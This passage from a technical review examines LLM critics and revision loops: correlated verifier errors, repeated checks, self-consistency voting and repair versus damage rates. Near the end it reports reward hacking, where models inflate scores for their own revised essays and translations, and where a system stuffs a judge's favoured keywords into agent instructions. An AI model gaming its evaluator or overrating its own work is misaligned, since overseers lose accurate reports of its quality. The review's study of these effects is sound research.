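According to the formula, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so any number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. About half of the shared mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction", so the exact figure may not carry over to other tasks.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, in a different set of ten judges. By the same formula, these ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. But the correlation was higher among the most accurate commercial models, including those from different companies, so switching from one leading company's model to another's may help less than expected.

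A different model can still be a much better critic than the writer. Lu and colleagues found that checking across model families brought larger gains than self-checking, and that reasoning training increased those gains. But a more capable critic doesn't always help much more than a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the writer was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard. On the hardest mathematics problems they analysed, verifiers levelled off at about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

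They also found that a good critic can make a weaker model almost as useful as a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the weaker model's errors.

How much a second critic's errors overlap with the first's can matter more than its overall accuracy. In the earlier example, a second critic that passed 20 of the 100 wrong drafts left 12 errors because it shared so many misses with the first. A weaker critic that passed 30 wrong drafts, but erred independently of the first, would leave about 6. You can find such a critic by running the candidates on drafts with known errors and counting how many of the first critic's misses each one catches.

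## Does asking the same model again help?

A revision loop can ask the same model again in two ways. The critic can check one draft several times, and the loop accepts the draft only if every check finds no errors. Or the writer can answer the question several times from scratch, and the system checks whether the answers agree. Both methods remove mistakes that vary from one call to the next but do little about mistakes the model makes nearly every time, so repetition usually stops helping sooner than you would expect if errors were independent across calls.

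### Five clean verdicts on one draft

If verdicts were independent, each clean one would multiply the odds that a draft is correct by (1 − *r*)/*f*, where *r* is the false rejection rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. For a critic that never rejects a correct draft and passes 30% of wrong ones, this factor is 3.3. If half the drafts are correct, five clean verdicts would then raise the odds from even to more than 400 to 1, a probability of 99.8%.

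This is right only if a wrong draft that has passed four checks still has a 30% chance of passing the fifth. The earlier example of 100 drafts shows why that is unlikely. Its critic passes 10% of visible errors and 90% of hidden ones. The first check passed 12 of the 40 wrong drafts, which is also 30%, but 9 of those 12 had hidden errors. A second check would pass 70% of the 12, and a third would pass 87% of the drafts that passed the second. The pass rate rises because the first check removes most of the visible errors, so most of the wrong drafts that reach later checks have hidden errors, which this critic usually misses.

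Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out the general case. Each wrong draft has its own probability, *α*, of passing a check, and the verdicts on any one draft are independent. A particular wrong draft then passes *k* checks with probability *α*^*k*. Let *m*ₖ be the average of *α*^*k* over all wrong drafts, and *p* the share of drafts that are correct. If the critic never rejects a correct draft, Bayes' rule gives

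P(correct | *k* clean verdicts) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ]

If *α* is the same for every wrong draft, *m*ₖ equals *f*^*k* and the independent calculation holds. If *α* varies, *m*ₖ is larger than *f*^*k* from the second check onwards. The chance that a wrong draft passes one more check after passing *k* is *m*ₖ₊₁/*m*ₖ. This is the average of *α* over all wrong drafts, with each weighted by *α*^*k*, its chance of having passed the first *k* checks. After five checks, a draft with an *α* of 0.9 has 243 times the weight of one with an *α* of 0.3.

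One number, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong draft, summarises how much *α* varies:

*ρ* = (*m*₂ − *f*²) / [*f*(1 − *f*)]

*ρ* is zero when every wrong draft has the same chance of passing, and one when the critic always passes some wrong drafts and never passes the others. In Han's main example, half the drafts are correct, *f* is 0.3 and *ρ* is 0.3. *α* follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between zero and one. The second column below is calculated from these assumptions.

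| Check | Chance that a wrong draft still in the running passes it | Passed drafts that are correct, if verdicts were independent | Passed drafts that are correct, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2nd | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3rd | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5th | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10th | 86% | 99.999% | 98.2% |

After five checks, nearly 5% of the passed drafts are wrong, about twenty times as many as there would be if the checks were independent. Under these assumptions, reaching 99% reliability takes 15 checks instead of 4, and reaching 99.9% takes about 65 instead of 6.

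If a share *h* of wrong drafts passes the critic every time, *m*ₖ can't fall below *h*, and the share of passed drafts that are correct can't rise above *p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*]. With half the drafts correct and *h* at 10%, that limit is 91%. On a hard task where only 5% of drafts are correct, the limit for the same critic is 34%.

### When extra checks do harm

Real critics also reject correct drafts, and each extra check gives them another chance to do so. In Han's second example, a critic passes an average of 67% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones, with both rates varying from draft to draft. If half the drafts are correct to begin with, 69% of those that pass one check are correct. That share peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, whereas a calculation that treats the checks as independent gives a result close to 100%.

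The decline starts because the drafts this critic almost always passes include more wrong ones than correct ones. A wrong draft that has passed five checks has a 78% chance of passing the sixth, compared with 76% for a correct one, so the sixth check rejects a larger share of the remaining correct drafts than of the remaining wrong ones. Repeated checking also rejects most correct drafts, with only 18% passing the first five checks and about 1% passing all twenty.

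Han suggests that the harm disappears if the system writes a new draft after each rejection, since a false rejection then only leads to another attempt. New drafts do prevent the loss of work. Without them, the system has nothing to deliver for most of the tasks it had solved. But they don't improve reliability. If the new drafts have the same mix of correct and incorrect work as the old ones, the same share of those that pass will be correct, so reliability still peaks at five checks.

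### Measuring the correlation

Estimating *ρ* takes only two verdicts per error. You collect wrong drafts with known right answers, run the critic on each draft in two separate calls, and count how many drafts pass each call and how many pass both. If 30% pass each call and the verdicts are independent, about 9% will pass both. If 15% pass both instead, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.3. As with the false acceptance rate, the drafts should contain the writer's own mistakes.

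Han tested this on 4,000 simulated errors with a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. The ceiling, meaning the reliability that unlimited checks would reach, is much harder to measure. Han simulated one critic that always passed a tenth of the errors and another that passed the same tenth 97% of the time. In theory, the ceiling is 91% for the first and 100% for the second. Fifty verdicts per error distinguished the two critics, but five barely did. The difference hardly matters for a loop that runs five checks, since an error that passes 97% of the time gets through all five in 86% of cases.

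Han tested only on synthetic data and knew of no measurement of this correlation for a real writer and critic. So the 95.3% shows what a moderate correlation would do and is not a forecast for a particular system.

### Repeated verdicts from real models

Some evidence comes from real critics, though it doesn't give *ρ* directly. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded, asking each model three times with the same prompt. On one set, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times for 76.8% of the proofs. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs, was 75.5%. If each verdict had an independent 24.5% chance of error, all three would have agreed on only about 45% of the proofs. The comparison is rough because the error rate differs between correct and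 incorrect proofs, but it suggests that the model mostly repeats itself. When Naik and colleagues asked two of the models up to seven times, the share of unanimous verdicts fell only slowly.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a more extreme case with 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. Over three trials, ordinary prompts failed to detect the flawed statements in the invalid ones and kept rejecting some of the valid ones. A system that checked the proofs step by step found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

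A model may miss an error under one set of instructions but find it under another. Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to search for prompts that would make one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, identify the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The agent found 12 prompts that together exposed the errors in nearly all the proofs, while the strictest single prompt did so for 108. With one prompt, the model has to repair the proof and reject it if the repair needs a specific change. This makes use of a common failure in which a critic fills a gap with its own argument and then approves the proof.

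Prompts that catch that many errors also reject many good proofs, with the strictest rejecting up to 37%. The team therefore built a less strict set for general use, which makes twelve calls across eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on the proofs mentioned above from 75.5% to 85.2%. Running the best single prompt twelve times did worse, even though the researchers chose its passing threshold after seeing the results. They attribute this to highly correlated votes. For a system that can run twelve checks, these results favour using a variety of prompts over repeating the same one.

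### Reject on one complaint, or take a majority?

When several verdicts disagree, the system needs a rule for combining them. A majority vote works badly for errors that are hard to see. Suppose a single check catches a particular error 30% of the time. A majority of five checks will catch it only 16% of the time. If one complaint is enough to reject the draft, five checks will catch it 83% of the time.

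Iyengar also used the eight judges' verdicts to test majority voting, sending each call to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The number of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones, which improved success by up to 4.8 percentage points. Majority voting amplifies the verdict that most calls already give, so it helps only where most judges detect the error. Nine calls to a single model would probably vary even less than calls spread across these eight.

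Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, studied the stricter rule, which accepts a proof only if every check finds no errors. In their preliminary test, this rule worked steadily better as they added checks, while majority voting made almost no difference.

The paper's best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. This was more efficient than repeating the same check of the whole proof. GPT-5-mini's results on 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs were as follows (the first false acceptance rate comes from the paper's combined score).

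| | One check of the whole proof | Up to seven checks of the whole and its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proofs passed | 34% | 18% |
| Correct proofs rejected | 8% | 15% |
| Passed proofs that would be correct, if half of all proofs were | 73% | 82% |

This helps, but much less than independent checks would. Three of the seven checks cover an error in any one place: those of the whole proof, one half and one quarter. If each missed the error 34% of the time, independently of the others, only about 4% of wrong proofs would pass.

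Some of the extra rejections may be correct. Huang, Tang and colleagues read 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected although the experts had marked them correct. They judged that 10 contained a critical error the experts had missed, 6 had a minor flaw, and the complaints about the other 4 were nonsense. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 complaints were nonsense. Rejecting a draft after any complaint therefore suits a critic whose complaints are usually right, but could make the loop fail if the critic often reports errors that aren't there.

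They also put both kinds of repeated check into a revision loop and tested it on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 points out of 42 when it answered directly, 17 when the loop checked each whole proof 12 times, and 22 when the loop also checked the proof's parts. The first loop used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as answering directly, and the second used about eight times as many. Most of the gain came from one problem, which went from no points to six or seven, and both loops lowered the score on another from six to four. With one run on six problems, the difference between 17 and 22 could easily be luck.

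### Asking for the answer again

The second kind of repetition uses no critic. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, samples several answers from the model and takes a vote among them, ignoring the reasoning behind each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which 40 samples from Google's PaLM raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

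The right answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread over many different numbers, a large enough vote will be right almost every time. But if the same model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote will nearly always return that answer. Taking more samples more reliably identifies the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

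Voting can therefore make a correct answer less likely on some questions while raising average accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer, compared with taking one sample, on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

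Asking for more answers rarely overturns a wrong majority vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three reasoning models each answer 150 competition problems 16 times, and took a majority vote over each model's 16 responses to a problem. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could not have fixed most of the errors.

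They then drew eight more responses and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning of the same kind almost never changed the answer, and never did when seven of the eight had to agree. Having the same model write programs to solve the problem, and running them, worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, this corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. However, Ma and Zhang note that a program can run perfectly and still solve the wrong problem.

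### Stopping when the answers agree

Self-consistency can also supply a stopping rule. Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal et al., 2023) checks the answers after each new sample and stops once the leading answer is very likely to stay in the lead. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch are the same. Both methods therefore draw fewer samples for easy questions than for those where the answers disagree.

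These rules save a lot of computing. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated stopping at consensus on stored answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. This took 19.8 samples on average instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged at 60%. To save samples, the rule only has to predict the result of the full vote, which it did very well, but that result was usually wrong on these questions.

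Bahuguna found much the same with a simple rule that accepted the leading answer if at least six of eight samples agreed, and otherwise took all 64. For both models, the rule came within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote while using about two thirds of the samples. It couldn't identify the questions on which voting did harm.

### When does agreement mean the answer is right?

When a model gives the same answer repeatedly, that is usually some evidence that the answer is correct, but how much depends on the model. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 models to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, an American mathematics contest with whole-number answers. The answers had been collected by 53 people for a graduate course. Accuracy rose with agreement in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the correlation was never strong.

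Agreement between samples was most misleading for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, 28% of high-agreement answers were wrong. A small follow-up with Anthropic's models found a similar pattern, with 36% wrong for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate all these error rates.

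Many of these errors were stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every person who tried GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of the agreement depended more on an option's position than on its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same across all orderings for only 35% of them. Repeating a question in a different form can therefore expose this kind of agreement, while repeating it word for word would not.

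Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how repeated samples from a model come to agree on a wrong answer. They estimated how often the model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated new samples as independent draws with those frequencies. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on wrong GPQA answers and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Samples can therefore agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another if the model favors that answer on every draw, as with Han's repeated verdicts.

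Reasoning can make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the underlying model unchanged. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the sampled answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning on as with it off. With reasoning on, a user gets fewer wrong answers but is less likely to detect one by asking again and seeing whether the answers differ.

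Althoubi also describes a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues of errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples. These errors were no rarer in larger models. A detector based on disagreement between samples did slightly worse than chance at finding them, although it worked well on errors that varied from sample to sample.

### Agreement compared with a clean verdict

Ding compared two signals on 50 GPQA questions: the share of GPT-4.1 mini's samples that agreed, and the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its most common answer was correct. Agreement correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31 against 0.19), but with so few questions the difference could be chance. Neither signal was good enough to use alone when deciding whether to trust an answer.

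A majority vote over several attempts and a critic reading one draft can catch different mistakes. If a model slips in its arithmetic on one attempt in five, the other attempts will outvote the slip, even if a critic reading that solution would have missed it. But a vote ignores the reasoning, so it can't reveal that a correct answer rests on a bad argument. A critic can reveal this because it reads the draft, but the draft may also mislead it, which can't happen when the model starts afresh.

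Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to check a draft by solving the problem themselves. When a critic does this, reviewing the draft is mostly the same as answering the question again. If the critic finds no errors, a second attempt has reached the same answer, which is close to one more vote for it. Counting that as separate confirmation would overstate the evidence.

Agreement is much harder to use when the output is an essay, a report or a proof. A program can easily check whether two answers are both 42, but two good essays will never match word for word. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers usually group open-ended answers by meaning before counting them. Grouping requires another judgment, often by a language model, and works best when each answer makes one short claim. Two reports might agree on their conclusion, disagree on a date and omit the same important objection,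 and a single vote can't record all of that.

Proofs are harder to compare because every attempt ends with the conclusion stated in the problem. Similarity between the arguments is not a reliable sign of correctness either, since correct proofs may use entirely different methods and wrong ones may skip the same hard step. One could compare the drafts claim by claim, but a claim that appears in only one draft might be made up or might be the best idea in any of them.

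## What does repeated revision do to the work?

The earlier calculations assumed that the system discards a rejected draft or writes a new one. A revision loop instead returns the same draft with criticism. The reviser may fix the error, leave it, replace it with a different one or spoil something that was right. Two rates describe most of these outcomes. The repair rate, *c*, is the share of wrong drafts that one revision makes right, and the damage rate, *d*, is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong.

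### Revising every draft in every round

Suppose the model revises everything each round, whatever the critic reports. If a share *A* of the drafts is correct before a round, the share afterwards is

*A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)*c*

Accuracy stops changing when damage and repair cancel out, so that *Ad* = (1 − *A*)*c*. Solving for *A* gives the limit:

*c*/(*c* + *d*)

If each round repairs 30% of wrong drafts and damages 10% of correct ones, the share of correct drafts approaches 75%. At 75%, each round damages 7.5 of every 100 drafts and repairs 7.5 others. A set that starts 60% correct rises to 66% and then 69.6%. A set that starts 90% correct falls to 84%, then 80.4%, and to about 76% after five rounds, even though the model is three times as likely to repair a wrong draft as to damage a correct one.

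Revision therefore helps only when accuracy starts below the limit. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) shows that to break even, the repair rate must exceed the damage rate multiplied by *A*/(1 − *A*), where *A* is the accuracy before revision. The multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. If a writer is already right 95% of the time, revision lowers its accuracy when it damages more than one in 19 correct drafts, even if it repairs every wrong one.

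In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers once, with no new information. Two results with the same repair rate show how much the starting point matters.

| | First answers correct | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school mathematics | 17.4% | 35% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
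| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, damaged its correct answers more than three times as often but still improved a lot, because it had few correct answers to lose. It normally solves most of these problems, so much of its gain probably comes from a poor first prompt. Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. The wording of the request also affects how often revision damages or repairs answers. Zhang tried five wordings on the same first answers to the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The more forceful wordings added more damage to correct answers than repair of wrong ones.

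Models often fail to fix an error even when they correctly suspect one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that on one objective task, five models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, yet their accuracy hardly changed. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), when models replaced a wrong answer, the new answer was also wrong more than half the time in every group with enough data to measure this.

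Some models do much better. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a method where the model writes questions to check its own answer and then revises it. On three difficult sets of questions, the model repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of right ones. If those rates held over repeated revisions, accuracy would approach about 84%, so this kind of revision would improve most work on hard tasks.

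### How well does the equation fit real models?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same limit and tested it in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They asked each question again for five rounds, showing the model only its previous answer. They estimated the repair and damage rates from one round, then used the equation to predict accuracy in all five. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. When they gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers that ranged from 0% to 100% correct, its accuracy converged on the same value each time, as the equation implies.

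The tests used eight models and eight datasets but covered only some of the 64 combinations because of the cost. The evidence for the equation's fit is mainly a visual comparison of the curves. The equation also explains one failure in the tests well. Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt made Llama 3 8B abandon correct answers to mathematics problems. This lowered the limit below the model's starting accuracy, so its accuracy fell with each round.

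According to the theory, accuracy approaches 100% with repeated revision if a perfect checker keeps the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones and the model has some chance of repairing every wrong answer. In practice, the model may never solve some problems. GPT-4 left many unsolved even when Stechly and colleagues gave it a sound verifier.

Rates measured on one mix of problems may not apply to another. Reitich tested this on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, with one model answering again after seeing another model's worked solution. Average rates predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 percentage points when the mix stayed the same, but the average error was 7 percentage points when all the problems came from a single level.

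### When a clean verdict ends the loop

Yang and colleagues made the model complete every round of revision, so their results don't cover a loop that stops when the model finds no errors. In that kind of loop, a draft that passes the model's check is not revised again.

Suppose 60 of 100 first drafts are correct. The critic has a false acceptance rate of 0.4 and a false rejection rate of 0.1, and the repair and damage rates are the same as before. On the first check, the critic passes 54 correct drafts and 16 wrong ones. The other 30, 6 correct and 24 wrong, go to the reviser. On average, it repairs 7.2 of the wrong drafts and damages 0.6 of the correct ones, so 12.6 of the 30 are correct when the critic checks them again.

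To find where this ends, let *X* be the total number of times the critic sees a correct draft and *Y* the total number of times it sees a wrong one:

*X* = 60 + 0.09*X* + 0.18*Y*

*Y* = 40 + 0.01*X* + 0.42*Y*

The 0.09, for example, is the chance that the critic rejects a correct draft (0.1) multiplied by the chance that revision leaves it correct (0.9). The solution is *X* = 79.8 and *Y* = 70.3. The critic passes 90% of *X* and 40% of *Y*, so with no limit on rounds it eventually passes every draft, and about 72 of the 100 are correct. The percentages below come from unrounded numbers.

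| Check | Correct drafts that pass | Wrong drafts that pass | Share of passing drafts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 54 | 16 | 77% |
| 2nd | 11 | 7 | 62% |
| 3rd | 4 | 3 | 56% |
| All later checks | 3 | 2 | 55% |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 72% |

More than half of the wrong drafts the loop delivers, 16 in all, pass the first check and are never revised. Constant revision would eventually do slightly better, at 75% correct, because it keeps working on those drafts. But stopping when the check finds no errors also keeps correct drafts from being revised into wrong ones. If 90% of the first drafts were correct, this loop would deliver about 92% correct work, whereas constant revision would lower accuracy to 75%.

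*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) shows a similar benefit from having a judge at all. In its example of revision without a judge, the answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Adding a judge to decide whether each revision was an improvement ended the process earlier and avoided this decline. The comparisons measured which answer was preferred, so they don't show that the judge preserved correctness.

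In the worked case, halving the false acceptance rate would raise the final accuracy from 72% to 81%, and doubling the repair rate would raise it to 78%. Eliminating damage would add only half a percentage point, because this critic rarely sends back a correct draft. Redrawing rejected drafts instead of revising them would give 77%, since 60% of new drafts are correct, compared with 42% of drafts returning from their first revision. This probably overstates the benefit of redrawing, because in practice the tasks whose drafts are rejected tend to be harder.

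In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of loop with eight open models on six sets of questions. The model reasons one step at a time, then judges its answer. If it rejects the answer, it identifies the first wrong step and rewrites the solution from there. The loop ends when the model accepts its answer, when it rejects the answer but can't find a wrong step, or when it reaches the limit on rounds.

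| How the loop ended | Right first answers that ended wrong | Wrong first answers that ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean verdict | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Rejected, but no wrong step found | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| Round limit | 77.4% | 5.4% |

The critic used by Samanta and colleagues passed about 32% of wrong answers and rejected about 33% of correct ones. Their revision loop made 10.9% of correct first answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of wrong ones, which would lower accuracy whenever more than 36% of first answers were right. These new errors were far more common in runs that ended without the critic approving an answer, so the researchers had the loop return the first answer in those cases. With this change, the loop produced a net gain in accuracy and beat Self-Refine and another self-correction method with seven of the eight models. A mediocre critic's approval can therefore still help decide whether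 to keep a revision.

### Does revision steer drafts towards what the critic likes?

The worked case assumed that the critic passes 40% of wrong drafts in every round. That share could rise if the reviser adapts to the critic, as Hegazy and colleagues warned. Two studies from 2024 looked for this effect by comparing a model's scores for its own revisions with an outside measure of quality.

The essay study mentioned earlier, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started from 23 human-written college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 both judged and rewrote the essays for five rounds. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the model could see in each role, which gave 92 series of essays per model. Three people with a background in the humanities scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

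GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the human scores kept improving as the model's did. GPT-4's scores for its own essays were less inflated, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The judge's blind spots can't fully explain the gap. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and author saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The study therefore shows that the judge scores essays too highly when it shares a conversation with the author, not that the essays acquire flaws the model could never detect. Judging in a fresh context should remove much of the problem.

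In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models on translation, mathematics and writing sentences that include given concepts. The models translated from four languages with relatively little training data, including Yoruba and Igbo, and revised their translations for up to ten rounds. They scored their own translations from −25 to 0 (perfect) and kept a revision only if it scored higher than the last version.

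The scores the models gave their own translations improved much faster than an automatic measure of translation quality. One graduate student also scored a sample of 50 Yoruba translations. The table shows how many points higher the models' scores were than the student's, on average.

| | First translation | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

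The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations. Some of the growing gap would appear even without steering, because if scores are noisy and the system keeps only revisions that raise the score, it will tend to keep versions that the model overrated by chance.

Another experiment in the paper avoids that problem. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations from a separate system, without trying to improve them. The paraphrases were generally worse than the originals, but the models overrated them more. This is fairly good evidence that rewriting text in a model's own style can make the text's errors harder for that model to detect.

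In one revision loop, GPT-4 stopped penalising a translation error that it had not fixed. The source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and scored the translation −11, the same as the human score. After two revisions, the sentence still described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", but GPT-4 gave it a perfect score. The human score was still −11.

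The loops produced some real gains. Translations became more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, and the share of GPT-3.5's sentences that included all the required concepts rose from about 2% to about 20%. Feedback from a tool that could see a reference translation improved all three commercial models' translations. Larger versions of Llama 2 also overrated their own output less.

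These models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a system repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its scores from a model judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the rewritten instructions had the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose even though the added text was meaningless. The system optimised instructions over many trials, which is more likely to exploit a judge's weaknesses than revising one draft a few times.

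### Critics that keep finding faults

A critic can also fail by always finding more to complain about. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 30 pieces of work from the earlier study of fresh sessions, each with five planted errors. One review found an average of 2.6 planted errors per piece and made 5.2 false complaints, meaning complaints that matched no planted error. A second review, in any of three forms, found only 0.3 to 0.4 more planted errors and added 3.2 to 4.5 false complaints.

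Song attributes this to the request for new errors, which puts pressure on the reviewer to produce some after it has found the easy ones. Some of the "false" complaints may be real flaws that nobody planted, and nobody revised the work between reviews. Still, a loop that stops only when this reviewer reports no errors would rarely end before its round limit.

The risk that repeated revision will spoil a correct draft depends on how often the critic rejects the draft and how often a revision damages it. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of spoiling a correct draft. If the critic rejects correct drafts 10% of the time, the draft has a 99% chance of being accepted before a revision spoils it. If the critic rejects them 90% of the time, that chance falls to 53%. In tests by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected correct graph colourings more than 90% of the time.

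Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, traced what happened each time a reviewing model rejected a solution. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. It then reviewed its own solutions and revised the ones it rejected, once each. For comparison, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed the same solutions, and Gemini again did the revising.

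| | Gemini reviews its own work | gpt-oss-20b reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answers made right | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answers made wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers | 23 | 12 |
| Rejected answers left unchanged | 24 | 4 |
| Final number correct | 58 | 64 |

Gemini caught more of its errors than the other reviewer did, but it also rejected 18 of its correct answers, over a third of them. Only three of the 18 became wrong, because Gemini kept its original answer in the other 15 cases. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final score would have been 43, well below where it started. A final score can therefore make a critic look better than it is when the writer tends to keep its original answers. In a loop that continues until the critic finds no errors,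 those 15 answers would go back to the same critic and might be changed to wrong ones in a second or third round.

The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have led them to complain about missing steps. The final scores of 58 and 64 could also differ by chance, but the difference in false rejections is far too large for that.

Removing bad complaints before they reach the reviser can help. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers that missed few real problems in scientific papers also criticised too much. A method that rechecks the review removed 4.7 concerns per paper while barely changing how many real issues the review covered.

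### Are the remaining errors new?

To show that revision created a hidden error, a study has to establish that the error was absent before the revision and that the critic misses it afterwards. Most studies establish only one of these.

Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. The revisions broke 28 of them. When the model was also given material from another model to help it, it broke 100. The revisions certainly introduced these errors, but the tests detected them, and no critic judged the revised programs.

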